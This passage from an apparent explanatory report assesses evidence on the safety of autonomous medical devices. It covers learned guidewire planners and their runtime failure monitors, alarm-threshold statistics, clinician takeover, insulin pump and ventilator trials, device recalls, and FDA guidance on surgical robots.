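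The method is promising for devices that engineers can't model well, but it gives up the Simplex guarantee. Shithil and Liu state that it can't guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learned from limited data. Despite the method's allowance for uncertainty, the critic missed 43% of the unsafe USB attempts when the researchers created unfamiliar conditions by adding distracting objects and rearranging the cables.

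### Predicting a failure

A runtime monitor watches the planner during a procedure and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Robertshaw and colleagues built one for each stretch of the jugular route. Each monitor is a small recurrent network trained on recordings of the finished planner's simulated attempts. At each step it receives the planner's inputs, the change since the previous step, and how much of the allotted time has passed. It outputs the probability that the attempt will fail within the next 20 steps, or about 2.7 seconds. A probability of 50% or more triggers a visual warning.

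In simulation the results were close to perfect:

| Stretch and veins | Failures detected | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Median warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jugular vein to sinus, training veins | 36 of 36 | 5 of 214 (2.3%) | 23 steps |
| Along the sinus, training veins | 4 of 4 | 2 of 246 (0.8%) | 22 steps |
| Jugular vein to sinus, hold-out veins | 144 of 145 (99.3%) | 7 of 105 (6.7%) | 27 steps |
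| Along the sinus, hold-out veins | 21 of 21 | 2 of 229 (0.9%) | 22 steps |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a simple timer might have matched them. The only simulated failure the study describes is running out of time after 450 steps. The monitor had access to the elapsed time, and its training labels marked the last 20 steps of each failed attempt. Successful attempts took 10 to 13 seconds on average, so a warning after 57 seconds would have caught every failure and probably caused few false alarms.

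The timing of the warnings fits this explanation. On the longer stretch of the hold-out veins, the wire probably got stuck early in most failed attempts, yet the median first warning came only 27 steps, or 3.6 seconds, before the attempt ended. A monitor that responded to the stuck wire itself could have warned much earlier.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in other robots. Monitors that add up a score over the whole attempt detected failures late, and they did much better on tasks where failed attempts last longer than successful ones. The researchers concluded that these monitors recognise failures mainly by how long an attempt lasts.

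On the physical model, the jugular monitor's predicted risk rose before failures but also during successful runs. In successful runs, the average risk was above the 50% warning threshold for much of the later part of the longer stretch and reached roughly 40% to 60% on the shorter one. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that differences in motion, timing or measured position made the monitor's predictions less reliable. Successful physical runs took between 85 and 188 seconds on average, so timing alone could explain much of the problem. The team recommends recalibrating the monitor with physical data before anyone relies on it.

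Even a well-calibrated version would predict only the kinds of failure it had learned from. The 99.3% to 100% detection rates don't apply to perforations, because the simulated attempts contained none.

### How many alarms would be true?

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still give mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give the standard formula:

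share of alarms that are true = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of procedures that fail, D is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and F is the share of successful procedures that also trigger one. Suppose a planner fails in 100 of 10,000 procedures (π = 1%) and the monitor detects 99% of failures (D = 99%). The table uses the highest and lowest false-alarm rates (F) from the jugular simulations.

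| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 99 | 663 | 13% |
| 0.8% | 99 | 79 | 56% |

In the simulated test with the 6.7% rate, 144 of the 151 alarms (95%) were true. This share was high because the planner failed in more than half of its attempts. If the planner failed only 1% of the time and the monitor stayed the same, 87% of the alarms would be false. For an injury that occurs in 1 in 1,000 procedures, 98% to 99% of the alarms would be false.

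### Setting the alarm threshold

A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold from a set of successful runs. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied it to robots that handle household objects on written instructions. They recorded 50 successful runs, took the monitor's highest score from each and sorted the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the kth score in that list:

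k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of runs and α is the accepted false-alarm rate. With 50 runs and an α of 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. Two of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 51, or 3.9%.

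The method makes no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution and works for any monitor. But a developer who wanted a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would need at least 124 successful runs.

The guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of 50 runs the developer might have recorded. For any single set, there is a 28% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, as Römer and colleagues point out about their own monitor. A monitor that produced random scores would also satisfy the guarantee but detect only about 4% of failures.

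Finally, the new run has to resemble the recorded ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits its version of the guarantee to cases without distribution shift. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists everyday causes of such a shift, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave, all of which a hospital would eventually have.

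Recent robotics experiments show that a failure monitor's accuracy can vary widely when conditions change. Lee and Har kept the thresholds of five monitors fixed while changing the objects' positions, the objects' appearance or the surroundings, in 12 combinations with 500 runs each. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged. Guessing would score 50% on this measure. The monitors averaged between 57% and 76%, and the best one ranged from 61% to just over 90% depending on the change. When a physical robot had to handle a black cup instead of a green one, the most accurate monitor was the one that had ranked fourth in simulation.

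Römer and colleagues set their thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1% to 10% and tested them on five tasks, some with altered objects or positions. Their monitor raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain. One version with the conformal guarantee detected 72% of failures but raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. The altered conditions may have contributed to this higher rate. The researchers also used the same runs to train part of the monitor and to set the threshold, and strictly speaking the guarantee doesn't hold when those runs overlap. A threshold without the guarantee detected 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs.

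*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) lets the threshold vary during the task, which suits scores that normally rise and fall as the robot works. Its guarantee also covers only false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold and notes that researchers usually calibrate on familiar tasks because the unseen ones aren't available yet. A developer of a guidewire planner would likewise have to calibrate it before seeing the next patient's arteries.

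Podolinsky and colleagues trained and tested their monitor 14 times, using ten different ways of dividing simulated tasks into familiar and unseen ones. Standard conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of cases on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on unseen ones. The researchers' alternative also uses failed runs, so it can set targets for both false alarms and early detection. Whenever it produced a threshold, it met both targets on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of cases, depending on how strict the target was.

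For most of the targets, the method gave no threshold in between 4 and 7 of the 14 cases. This is useful because the developer learns before release that the monitor can't meet the requirements. However, the method needs recorded failures, which is a disadvantage in medicine because a developer can collect them in a simulator or a printed artery, but not in patients.

Another response to shift is to let the threshold adjust itself during use. The monitor raises it after every alarm and lowers it slightly after every step without one:

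new threshold = old threshold + η × (A − α)

A is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if not, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Adding up the changes over T steps gives:

alarm rate = α + (last threshold − first threshold) / (η × T)

If the threshold stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the alarm rate settles at α under any conditions. The formula doesn't depend on whether the alarms were correct. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) explains that such a monitor adapts to a slow fault as it does to harmless drift. If a catheter's coating wore away over several months, the scores and the threshold could rise together, keeping the alarm rate on target while the planner got worse.

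### When one fault blinds both

Suppose the planner fails in 1% of procedures and the monitor misses 1% of failures. If the two are independent, a failure goes undetected in 0.01 × 0.01 of procedures, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a fifth of the planner's failures come from a fault that also blinds the monitor, which still misses 1% of the others:

0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.00208

This is about 1 in 480, more than 20 times as often. A better monitor of the same kind would hardly help, because even if it caught every failure not caused by a shared fault, the rate would still be 1 in 500. To reduce the rate to 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to cut shared faults from 20% of failures to about 9%.

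The jugular monitor could easily share a fault with its planner, since both rely on the same tracking program. If that program mistakes another part of the wire for the tip, the planner steers and the monitor evaluates the attempt from the same wrong position. Robertshaw and colleagues warn that the monitor may not detect tracking errors, hardware faults or failures by other planners.

Several of the robotics monitors are even more closely tied to their planners. Römer and colleagues' monitor reuses the part of the planner that processes images. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor takes its input from inside the planner's network and adds only about a tenth of a millisecond per step. Lee and Har make small random changes to the planner's weights and measure how much the resulting commands disagree. These methods can reveal that a planner is uncertain, but they are less likely to catch one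 that is confidently wrong because of a faulty image.

A monitor with its own sensor, such as a force gauge at the motor or a second tracking program, would share fewer faults with the planner. The developer would still have to measure how many remain. She could introduce faults, such as a frozen image or a displaced tip position, and count how often the planner fails without an alarm. Multiplying the planner's error rate by the monitor's is not enough, because that assumes their failures are independent, which she still has to prove.

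### Can a clinician take over in time?

The jugular monitor's 2.7-second horizon gives a clinician little time to take over. The clinician has to notice the warning, look at the X-ray image, work out what is wrong and choose a movement. If the planner kept advancing at full speed in that time, the wire could travel 107 mm. The study did not measure how quickly a clinician could take over.

Most research on takeover times concerns drivers. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when not under time pressure. People react faster in an emergency, and a clinician watching one short procedure may be more alert than a driver on a motorway. But the clinician has to interpret a flat image of a wire in a branching vessel, which is harder than looking at the road. Given the driving figures, it is unwise to assume that 2.7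 seconds is enough, although they don't show that it is too short for every clinician.

A warning prevents a failure only if the monitor detects the failure, the clinician responds in time, and her response works. If the probabilities of these steps are 99%, 50% and 90%, warnings prevent about 45% of failures, the product of the three. Raising detection to 100% would add less than half a percentage point, so it would help far more to warn the clinician earlier or to have the robot slow down by itself while she assesses the situation.

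People tend to accept what an automated system suggests, or to assume that all is well because it has raised no alarm. This automation bias makes the human response even less reliable. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues measured the tendency to accept suggestions by asking 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI program. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

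A clinician supervising a planner may trust the monitor's alarms too little or too much. If 87% of alarms are false, she may reasonably start to ignore them and miss the true ones. If the alarms are nearly always right, she may stop watching the image between them and miss failures that the monitor doesn't detect. Experience helps with both problems, but it didn't remove the bias in the mammogram study.

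Developers therefore have to test the planner, the monitor and the clinician together. Robertshaw and colleagues propose comparing clinicians working without the monitor, clinicians who receive warnings, and a system that responds automatically. The test should include failures that trigger no alarm, because a clinician who handles every warning well may still be slow to notice a problem without one.

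### When stopping is dangerous

An automatic response avoids the delay of a human takeover, but it needs a safe action to carry out. Stopping a guidewire in a wide, straight vessel is usually harmless for a few seconds, but a surgical robot that stops just after nicking an artery leaves the patient bleeding. Stopping an insulin pump protects a patient whose blood sugar is too low, but it endangers one who needs the insulin if nobody restarts the pump.

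The jugular team tried automatic withdrawal in the printed veins. When the predicted risk stayed above 80% for six steps in a row, the robot pulled the guidewire back for ten steps, which would be about 53 mm at the simulator's speed and pace. The team ran no matched attempts without withdrawal, so the results can't show whether it helped. The researchers warn that withdrawal could prolong the procedure, bring the wire into repeated contact with the wall, or interrupt a planner that was about to recover. They recommend that a clinician control whether the response is switched on.

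False alarms determine how harmless the response has to be. Let H be the harm that stopping prevents when an alarm is true, and C the harm it causes when the alarm is false. If p is the share of alarms that are true, stopping reduces expected harm when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If 13% of alarms are true, stopping is worthwhile only when an unnecessary stop does less than about 15% of the harm that a necessary stop prevents. If 56% are true, stopping is worthwhile even when an unnecessary stop does slightly more harm than a necessary one prevents. Suppose an unnecessary withdrawal of the wire does half as much harm as a short delay. With 13% true alarms, the robot should not withdraw the wire to prevent a delay, but it should withdraw it to prevent a perforation, which does far more harm.

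To follow this rule, the robot would need a monitor that can distinguish the two kinds of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their monitor to predict the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a lack of progress, and suggest responding to the most dangerous of the three most likely types. On unseen tasks, the true type was among those three up to 44% more often than if the monitor had always named the three most common types. They demonstrated corrections based on these predictions but did not systematically test how often the corrections prevent a failure.

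The safe response also changes during a procedure. A developer could list the stages and assign each one an action, such as holding still in a wide vessel or withdrawing slowly from a side branch. Some stages may have no safe action that a machine can carry out alone. The planner should not begin such a stage unless a clinician is at the controls and ready to finish it by hand.

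## What have automatic devices in clinical use shown?

Patients already rely on devices that act without a command for each step, mainly insulin pumps and ventilators. In randomised trials, automatic insulin pumps controlled blood sugar better than the alternatives, and an automatic ventilator did about as well as intensive care staff. Engineers wrote nearly all of these controllers, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned planners. The devices' record is better evidence that trials can miss serious faults, since several, including one with more than 1,200 reported injuries, were discovered only after the devices were on sale.

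### Conventional, adaptive or learned?

An adaptive controller falls between a conventional one and a learned one. Engineers write its formulas, but it changes some settings as it collects data from the patient. Pinsker, Dassau and colleagues (2022) tested a controller that adapted every week (*Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery*).

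| Device | Controller | What it does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ insulin system | Conventional | Raises, lowers or stops insulin |
| Omnipod 5 insulin system | Adaptive | Raises, lowers or stops insulin |
| iLet bionic pancreas | Adaptive | Makes every dosing decision, starting from body weight |
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (experimental) | Learned, by copying a conventional controller | Sets insulin doses |
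| INTELLiVENT-ASV ventilator | Conventional | Sets the size and rate of breaths, the pressure and the oxygen |
| Maestro surgical assistant | Learned recognition of instruments | Moves the camera to follow an instrument |

### Better blood sugar on average

An automatic insulin system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a controller that adjusts the dose. Too much insulin can cause severe hypoglycaemia, in which blood glucose falls so low that the person may need someone else's help or lose consciousness. Too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Trials mostly measure time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L.

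The main trial of Control-IQ lasted six months and included 168 people aged 14 or over. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the automatic system, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% with an ordinary pump and sensor. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* describes a 13-week trial of 102 children aged two to six, in which time in range rose from 57% to 69% with Control-IQ and from 55% to 56% with standard care. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials of Control-IQ and found an average gain of 11.75 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.5 to 14.0.

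The same trials are much less informative about severe events. Among the young children, two of the 68 who used Control-IQ had severe lows, as did one of the 34 who did not. The rates are identical, but with only three events, chance could easily have made them very different. Tauschmann, Thabit and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, compared 46 people using an automatic system with 40 controls for 12 weeks. They recorded no severe lows and one case of ketoacidosis, which followed a failure of the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body.

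### Events too rare for the trials

*Two Years with a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, a study of Omnipod 5, found that these events were rare, with 2.04 severe lows and 0.24 cases of ketoacidosis per 100 person-years. The ketoacidosis rate is very rough because it rests on a single case. The Control-IQ trial covered about 84 person-years across both groups. The table shows how many events a trial of that size could be expected to find at the Omnipod rates, and how much larger it would have to be to find more.

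| | Severe lows | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events in 84 person-years | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Person-years for a 95% chance of seeing one event | about 150 | about 1,250 |
| Person-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate | about 1,200 | about 10,000 |

Pooling trials helps, but not enough to show whether automatic systems make severe lows more or less common. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 trials with 901 participants and found that time in range improved by 11.5 points. Severe lows were 1.70 times as common with automatic systems (interval 0.63 to 4.60) in the four trials that reported them separately. For the iLet, *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* gives an odds ratio for severe lows of 2.22 (interval 0.83 to 5.94). Both results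 are compatible with a modest reduction in severe lows and with a large increase.

Ketoacidosis is more worrying. Seven of the eight cases that Steiman de Visser and colleagues found were in the groups using automatic systems. They report a ratio of 2.24, with an interval from 1.13 to 4.42, yet in their summary they describe the systems as not increasing adverse events. The interval looks too narrow for eight cases. About 58% of participants in the 11 trials used an automatic system, so if the systems made no difference, at least seven of the eight cases would fall in that group by chance about 9% of the time. This is a reason to keep tracking cases, but it doesn't establish that the systems raise the risk.

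*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of trials in children, attributes the ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as intended, rather than to the algorithm. Knowing the cause helps the manufacturer decide what to fix, but a patient's risk comes from the whole system, so a developer who counted only software failures would miss much of it.

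Studies after authorisation are larger or longer but usually have no control group. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* found fewer severe lows and less ketoacidosis over a year than in historical data, which came from different people treated at a different time. Comparisons without a control group can be misleading. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, which tested an open-source system, participants reported severe lows at a rate of 181 per 100 person-years in the three months before joining and 18.7 during the six months of the study. Automation may explain part of that tenfold fall, but people often change treatment after a bad spell, and their next few months would probably have been better anyway.

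### Faults that appeared after release

In February 2024, Tandem, which makes the pump used with Control-IQ, released a new version of its iPhone app. The app kept crashing and relaunching, which could drain the pump's battery and stop the insulin. MedTech Dive cites 224 injury reports in about two months, and Medical Device Network reports 85,863 affected devices, with no deaths by mid-April.

That is about one reported injury for every 383 devices. At that rate, a trial of 168 people would have had a 64% chance of recording no injuries, even with the faulty app. A larger trial before authorisation wouldn't have revealed the fault, because it came with a later update. Tandem's first repair, released in March, was incomplete. In August the company warned that some batteries might still be running down, and according to the FDA it then released a second repair.

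Manufacturing faults can be far rarer. In May 2026, Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reported that about 7 million Omnipod pods might have a small tear in the tube that carries insulin under the skin. The company knew of 24 serious adverse events and no deaths. About 60% of the pods had been used or had expired, so there was roughly one reported event for every 175,000 of them. A six-month trial with 168 people would use about 10,000 pods, since each lasts three days. Even if all of those pods had come from the affected batches, the researchers would probably have seen no serious adverse events from the fault. Insulet had already issued a correction in March for a different tubing fault, which Daily Hornet's *Insulet Recalls Omnipod 5 Insulin Pumps After 18 Serious Injuries Reported* linked to hospital admissions and ketoacidosis.

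The largest number of injuries came from a safety feature in Tandem's Mobi pump, which suspends insulin when it detects a blockage. Some pumps raised the alarm when nothing was blocked, and the insulin stayed off until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). A separate software fault in the same model set off false warnings of motor failure, which also stopped the insulin. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 medical device recalls to know* lists four serious injuries from that fault. A monitor that stops treatment can therefore itself cause harm, so developers have to test it as carefully as the controller.

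None of these recalls involved a controller that calculated the wrong dose. Ferguson and Lin (2024), in *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, found a similar pattern in reports to the FDA up to 2023. The most common problems they identified were broken pumps (26 reports), wrong glucose readings (15) and faulty battery caps (12). Their estimates of how often each brand fails are much weaker, because they had to guess the sales figures and assumed people report only one event in 100.

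Most device faults do not hurt anyone. In the two-year Omnipod study, users averaged 0.31 device deficiencies per month, or nearly four a year, and most involved the pod. Severe events were still rare, presumably because users usually noticed the fault in time and replaced the part.

### Harm while the automatic system was off

Some of the severe glucose lows in trials happened after the automatic system had stopped working. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed-loop system over 3–4 weeks* describes two. In both, the controller had predicted low glucose and suspended insulin, but then the wireless connection to the pump failed, and the severe low followed roughly an hour later. Exercise during the day probably contributed to one. The user probably caused the other by delivering too much insulin while changing an infusion set.

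In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy*, a trial in 26 people on dialysis, the only episode of severe hypoglycemia during the automatic period came when the system had been off for at least 24 hours. The researchers still counted it against the system. Developers of surgical planners should do the same. If a planner hands over a guidewire in a difficult position and the clinician then perforates the vessel, the perforation should count against the planner, because patients offered the planner are also exposed to its handovers.

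### Neural networks that set the dose

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) includes seven randomised trials from a search up to July 2026. Only two tested a neural network as the main controller of an insulin pump.

Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) trained a network to copy a conventional controller that calculates each dose from a model of the patient. The training data came from about 4.5 million simulated days of the original controller's use. Adults who already used automatic systems (fifteen, according to the UVA School of Medicine) then spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with each controller, in random order.

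| | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Time below range | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Time to calculate a dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

When the two controllers received identical inputs, their insulin doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. No adverse events occurred among the 15 participants, but a sample that small is still compatible with a serious event in up to 18% of such sessions.

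The network copied an existing controller, so the trial was not meant to show that learning produces better doses. The practical benefit was speed, which would let the controller run on a pump's small processor. Copying also made the network unusually easy to check, because researchers could compare it with the original controller dose by dose. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists three earlier randomised trials of that original. Developers of guidewire planners can't make the same comparison because nobody has a trusted controller for steering a guidewire through the neck.

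A network can closely match an algorithm on average and still make some large errors. In the second trial, Pryor and colleagues had six adults use a much smaller network, AIDANET, for a week of ordinary life under remote monitoring. 99% of the network's small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units, and none differed while glucose was below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L). If the network chose a dose every five minutes, the other 1% would amount to about three doses a day, and the size of those differences matters more than the average difference.

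The other learned or adaptive systems in the review left more of the decision to people or to conventional software:

- Ying and colleagues tested a machine-learning program that recommended insulin doses for hospital patients over five days. Time in range was 76.4%, compared with 73.6% when senior specialists chose the doses. Doctors followed 98.9% of the recommendations, so this was close to a test of the program acting alone. But the 1.1% they rejected may have included the most dangerous ones.
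- Jacobs and colleagues used a conventional controller with a neural network that could suspend insulin if it predicted a low. Both groups had this network, so the trial can't show whether it prevented any harm.
- Avari and colleagues tested a program that adapted its mealtime doses to the user's past meals. Fixed safety limits restricted a median of 5% of its recommendations. It didn't significantly improve time in range.

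Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted dosing was safe in the settings tested, but warn that the trials were few and often small. The safety evidence for neural networks that control a pump consists of less than two months of combined use by 21 participants.

### A ventilator in intensive care

INTELLiVENT-ASV measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in each breath, and adjusts the ventilator accordingly. It uses published formulas to find the size and rate of breath that take the least work. Staff choose the targets and can override the device at any time. The device also works within limits. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol, restricts the pressure left in the lungs between breaths to 5 to 12 cm of water.

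Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2013) observed 100 ICU patients on IntelliVent-ASV, an automated ventilation mode, and counted safety events, sensor failures and the times staff had to switch back to a conventional mode (*Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*). In a small randomised study of 24 patients (*Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*), staff made a median of two manual adjustments in 48 hours with IntelliVent-ASV, compared with 17 with conventional ventilation.

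The large trial, known as ACTiVE, came more than a decade later. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) analysed 1,201 patients in seven intensive care units. Patients on the automatic ventilator had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28, compared with 16.3 for those on conventional ventilation. The difference was not statistically significant. The table also includes safety results from The Bottom Line's appraisal of the trial, *ACTiVE*.

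| | Automatic | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed rescue treatment, such as turning face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The last two differences were no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had compared. Both may still be real, but better oxygen levels did not lead to fewer deaths or less time on the ventilator. Similarly, a lower force on the vessel wall may not mean fewer injuries.

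The trial's interval for the death rate runs from 14% lower to 25% higher, so The Bottom Line goes too far in saying the trial establishes that automatic ventilation is safe. At the upper end, about 43% of patients would have died within 28 days instead of 36.5%. The trial also excluded people with severe obesity, certain lung diseases or neuromuscular conditions, so it provides little evidence about them.

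Staffing also limits the ACTiVE result, because the patients were in well-staffed units where a clinician could step in. The Bottom Line suggests that automatic ventilation could help hospitals with fewer staff, and Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation by an FDA official, makes a similar case for pandemics. But using the ventilator to manage with fewer clinicians would make it harder for one to step in, so a hospital that did this would need its own evidence of safety.

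### A camera that follows the surgeon's instruments

The Maestro surgical assistant, made by Moon Surgical, is the closest of these devices to surgical autonomy. During keyhole surgery, its machine-learning software recognises the instruments in the camera image and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in the centre. The instrument recognition is clearly learned, but Agler, who gives this description among her examples of AI-enabled medical devices, doesn't say whether the rule that moves the camera is learned too. The goal of keeping one instrument centred is fixed, and the surgeon still performs the operation.

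A wrong camera movement is usually easy to see and undo, but it can still cause harm. If the camera follows the wrong instrument while the surgeon is cutting, she may lose sight of the tissue or a bleeding vessel. Agler warns that autonomous devices in general can carry out an error before anyone can stop it.

Moon Surgical (2026) says that version 2.7 of the software also positions the robot before surgery, and that training on new instruments and operating-room layouts has improved camera control. The company says the FDA has cleared its plan for making such changes. It also says the new version makes work easier for surgical teams, but its announcement gives no trial results or error rates to support this.

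Moon Surgical says it trains and tests its software on a dataset of more than 3,000 procedures. The company doesn't say how many of them used automatic camera control or how often that control went wrong, so the dataset is not a safety record. Even 3,000 automatic procedures without an injury would only just rule out an injury rate of 1 in 1,000.

### What carries over to surgery

The staged testing used for these devices would also suit a guidewire planner. Tests of the neural-network insulin controllers moved from simulation to supervised hotel sessions and then to a week of ordinary life, and tests of the ventilator moved from small studies to a trial of 1,201 patients. A guidewire planner could begin in wide, straight vessels with a clinician's hand on the controls, and move on to branches near the brain only after enough procedures without serious harm.

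Fallbacks carry over less easily because they depend on having time to act. When an insulin pump stops, its user may have hours to notice and can inject insulin by hand. That may be why Tandem reported no deaths among the 1,248 serious injuries. The monitor for the jugular planners gave about three seconds' warning, and a clinician can't reverse a perforation by taking over the controls.

Insulin controllers also have the advantage of sensors that track glucose, which is both the quantity the controller is designed to keep in range and the one doctors use to recognise danger. Sensors also supply the several measurements a ventilator needs. A guidewire planner has no sensor reading of the force on the vessel wall, so good results with insulin are weak evidence that a planner could avoid injuring a vessel.

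Surgeons will also have fewer cases to learn from. Insulin pumps run continuously on tens of thousands of people, so Tandem was able to collect 224 injury reports within about two months. A hospital that removed 180 clots a year with a planner would see an injury that occurs in 1 in 383 procedures about once every two years, and might well attribute it to bad luck. Hospitals that pooled their reports would also have to record how many procedures the planner performed and which software version it used, since they couldn't tell from the number of injuries alone whether the rate had changed.

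## What evidence do regulators ask for?

Regulators ask the makers of automatic devices for bench tests and evidence that clinicians can use the devices safely, and often for animal and clinical studies. Neither the FDA nor EU law sets a maximum failure rate for learned planners or routinely requires results from more than one training run. The FDA's new draft guidance on surgical robots leaves out autonomous ones. For now, the developer of a guidewire planner would have to use regulators' documents on other devices to work out what evidence to submit, and settle the remaining questions with the regulators directly.

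### Surgical robots with a surgeon in control

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For a Class II (moderate-risk) device, the manufacturer usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a route called 510(k). If nothing comparable exists, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to create a new category through a De Novo request. A Class III (high-risk) device generally needs premarket approval, which requires showing that the device itself is safe and effective.

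Robotically assisted surgical devices have generally gone through 510(k), which compares a new device with one already on the market. Yang and colleagues suggested in 2017 that some future robots might fall into Class III instead, and Agler warned developers in August 2026 that adding autonomy to a Class II device may mean it needs premarket approval. Premarket approval would make sense for a learned planner. A robot may have the same motors and instruments as an older joystick-controlled model, but regulators can't evaluate the software that now chooses the movements by comparing the two.

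In September 2026, the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for surgical robots. Its topics include system stability, latency (the delay between a command and the movement), control of the instruments' position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on these robots, which reached American operating rooms in 1992, according to an article by the insurer Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026).

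Many of these topics also matter for a learned planner, though the tests would have to change. If each observation reached the jugular planners one step late, a wire moving at full speed would be about 5 mm past the observed position. A surgeon who notices a lag can slow down, but a frozen planner can compensate only if its training included similar delays.

The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. Medmarc reports that it excludes autonomous robots, robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, and interventional catheters, although the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to the first two. Two of these exclusions therefore apply to a guidewire planner. It is less clear whether the draft covers the gallbladder robot, because a surgeon could supervise it while it worked autonomously. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted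 Surgical Systems* describes robotically assisted devices as unable to operate without direct human control, which suggests that the agency did not have such a machine in mind.

Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The question about simulation matters most for learned planners. The clot-removal planners were trained entirely and tested mostly in simulators, where the vessels couldn't tear.

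The FDA is still gathering views on autonomy. Its *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) announced a public workshop for 2–3 December 2026 to hear about users' experience and discuss how to evaluate benefits and risks. According to Medmarc, the agenda also includes terminology, technical considerations and future policy. Meanwhile ARPA-H, a US health research agency, has announced up to $175.3 million over five years for work that includes autonomous robots to treat strokes, so the government is funding devices before the FDA has explained what evidence they will need.

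### Six risks of autonomy

Agler is a deputy office director at the FDA, and her presentation is an overview for developers, not formal guidance. She names six risks that autonomy may introduce. She then lists possible mitigations: human factors testing (studying how people use the device), bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, precision and accuracy testing, and validation of the algorithm. She doesn't match the tests to the risks, but the developer of a guidewire planner could answer each risk with evidence like this:

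| Risk on Agler's list | Evidence a developer could offer |
|---|---|
| The device carries out an error before anyone can stop it | Time from the first sign of trouble to injury, compared with clinicians' reaction times |
| Harm to the patient | Rates of perforation and other injuries in animals and patients |
| Users reject the automation | How often clinicians take over when the planner is working correctly |
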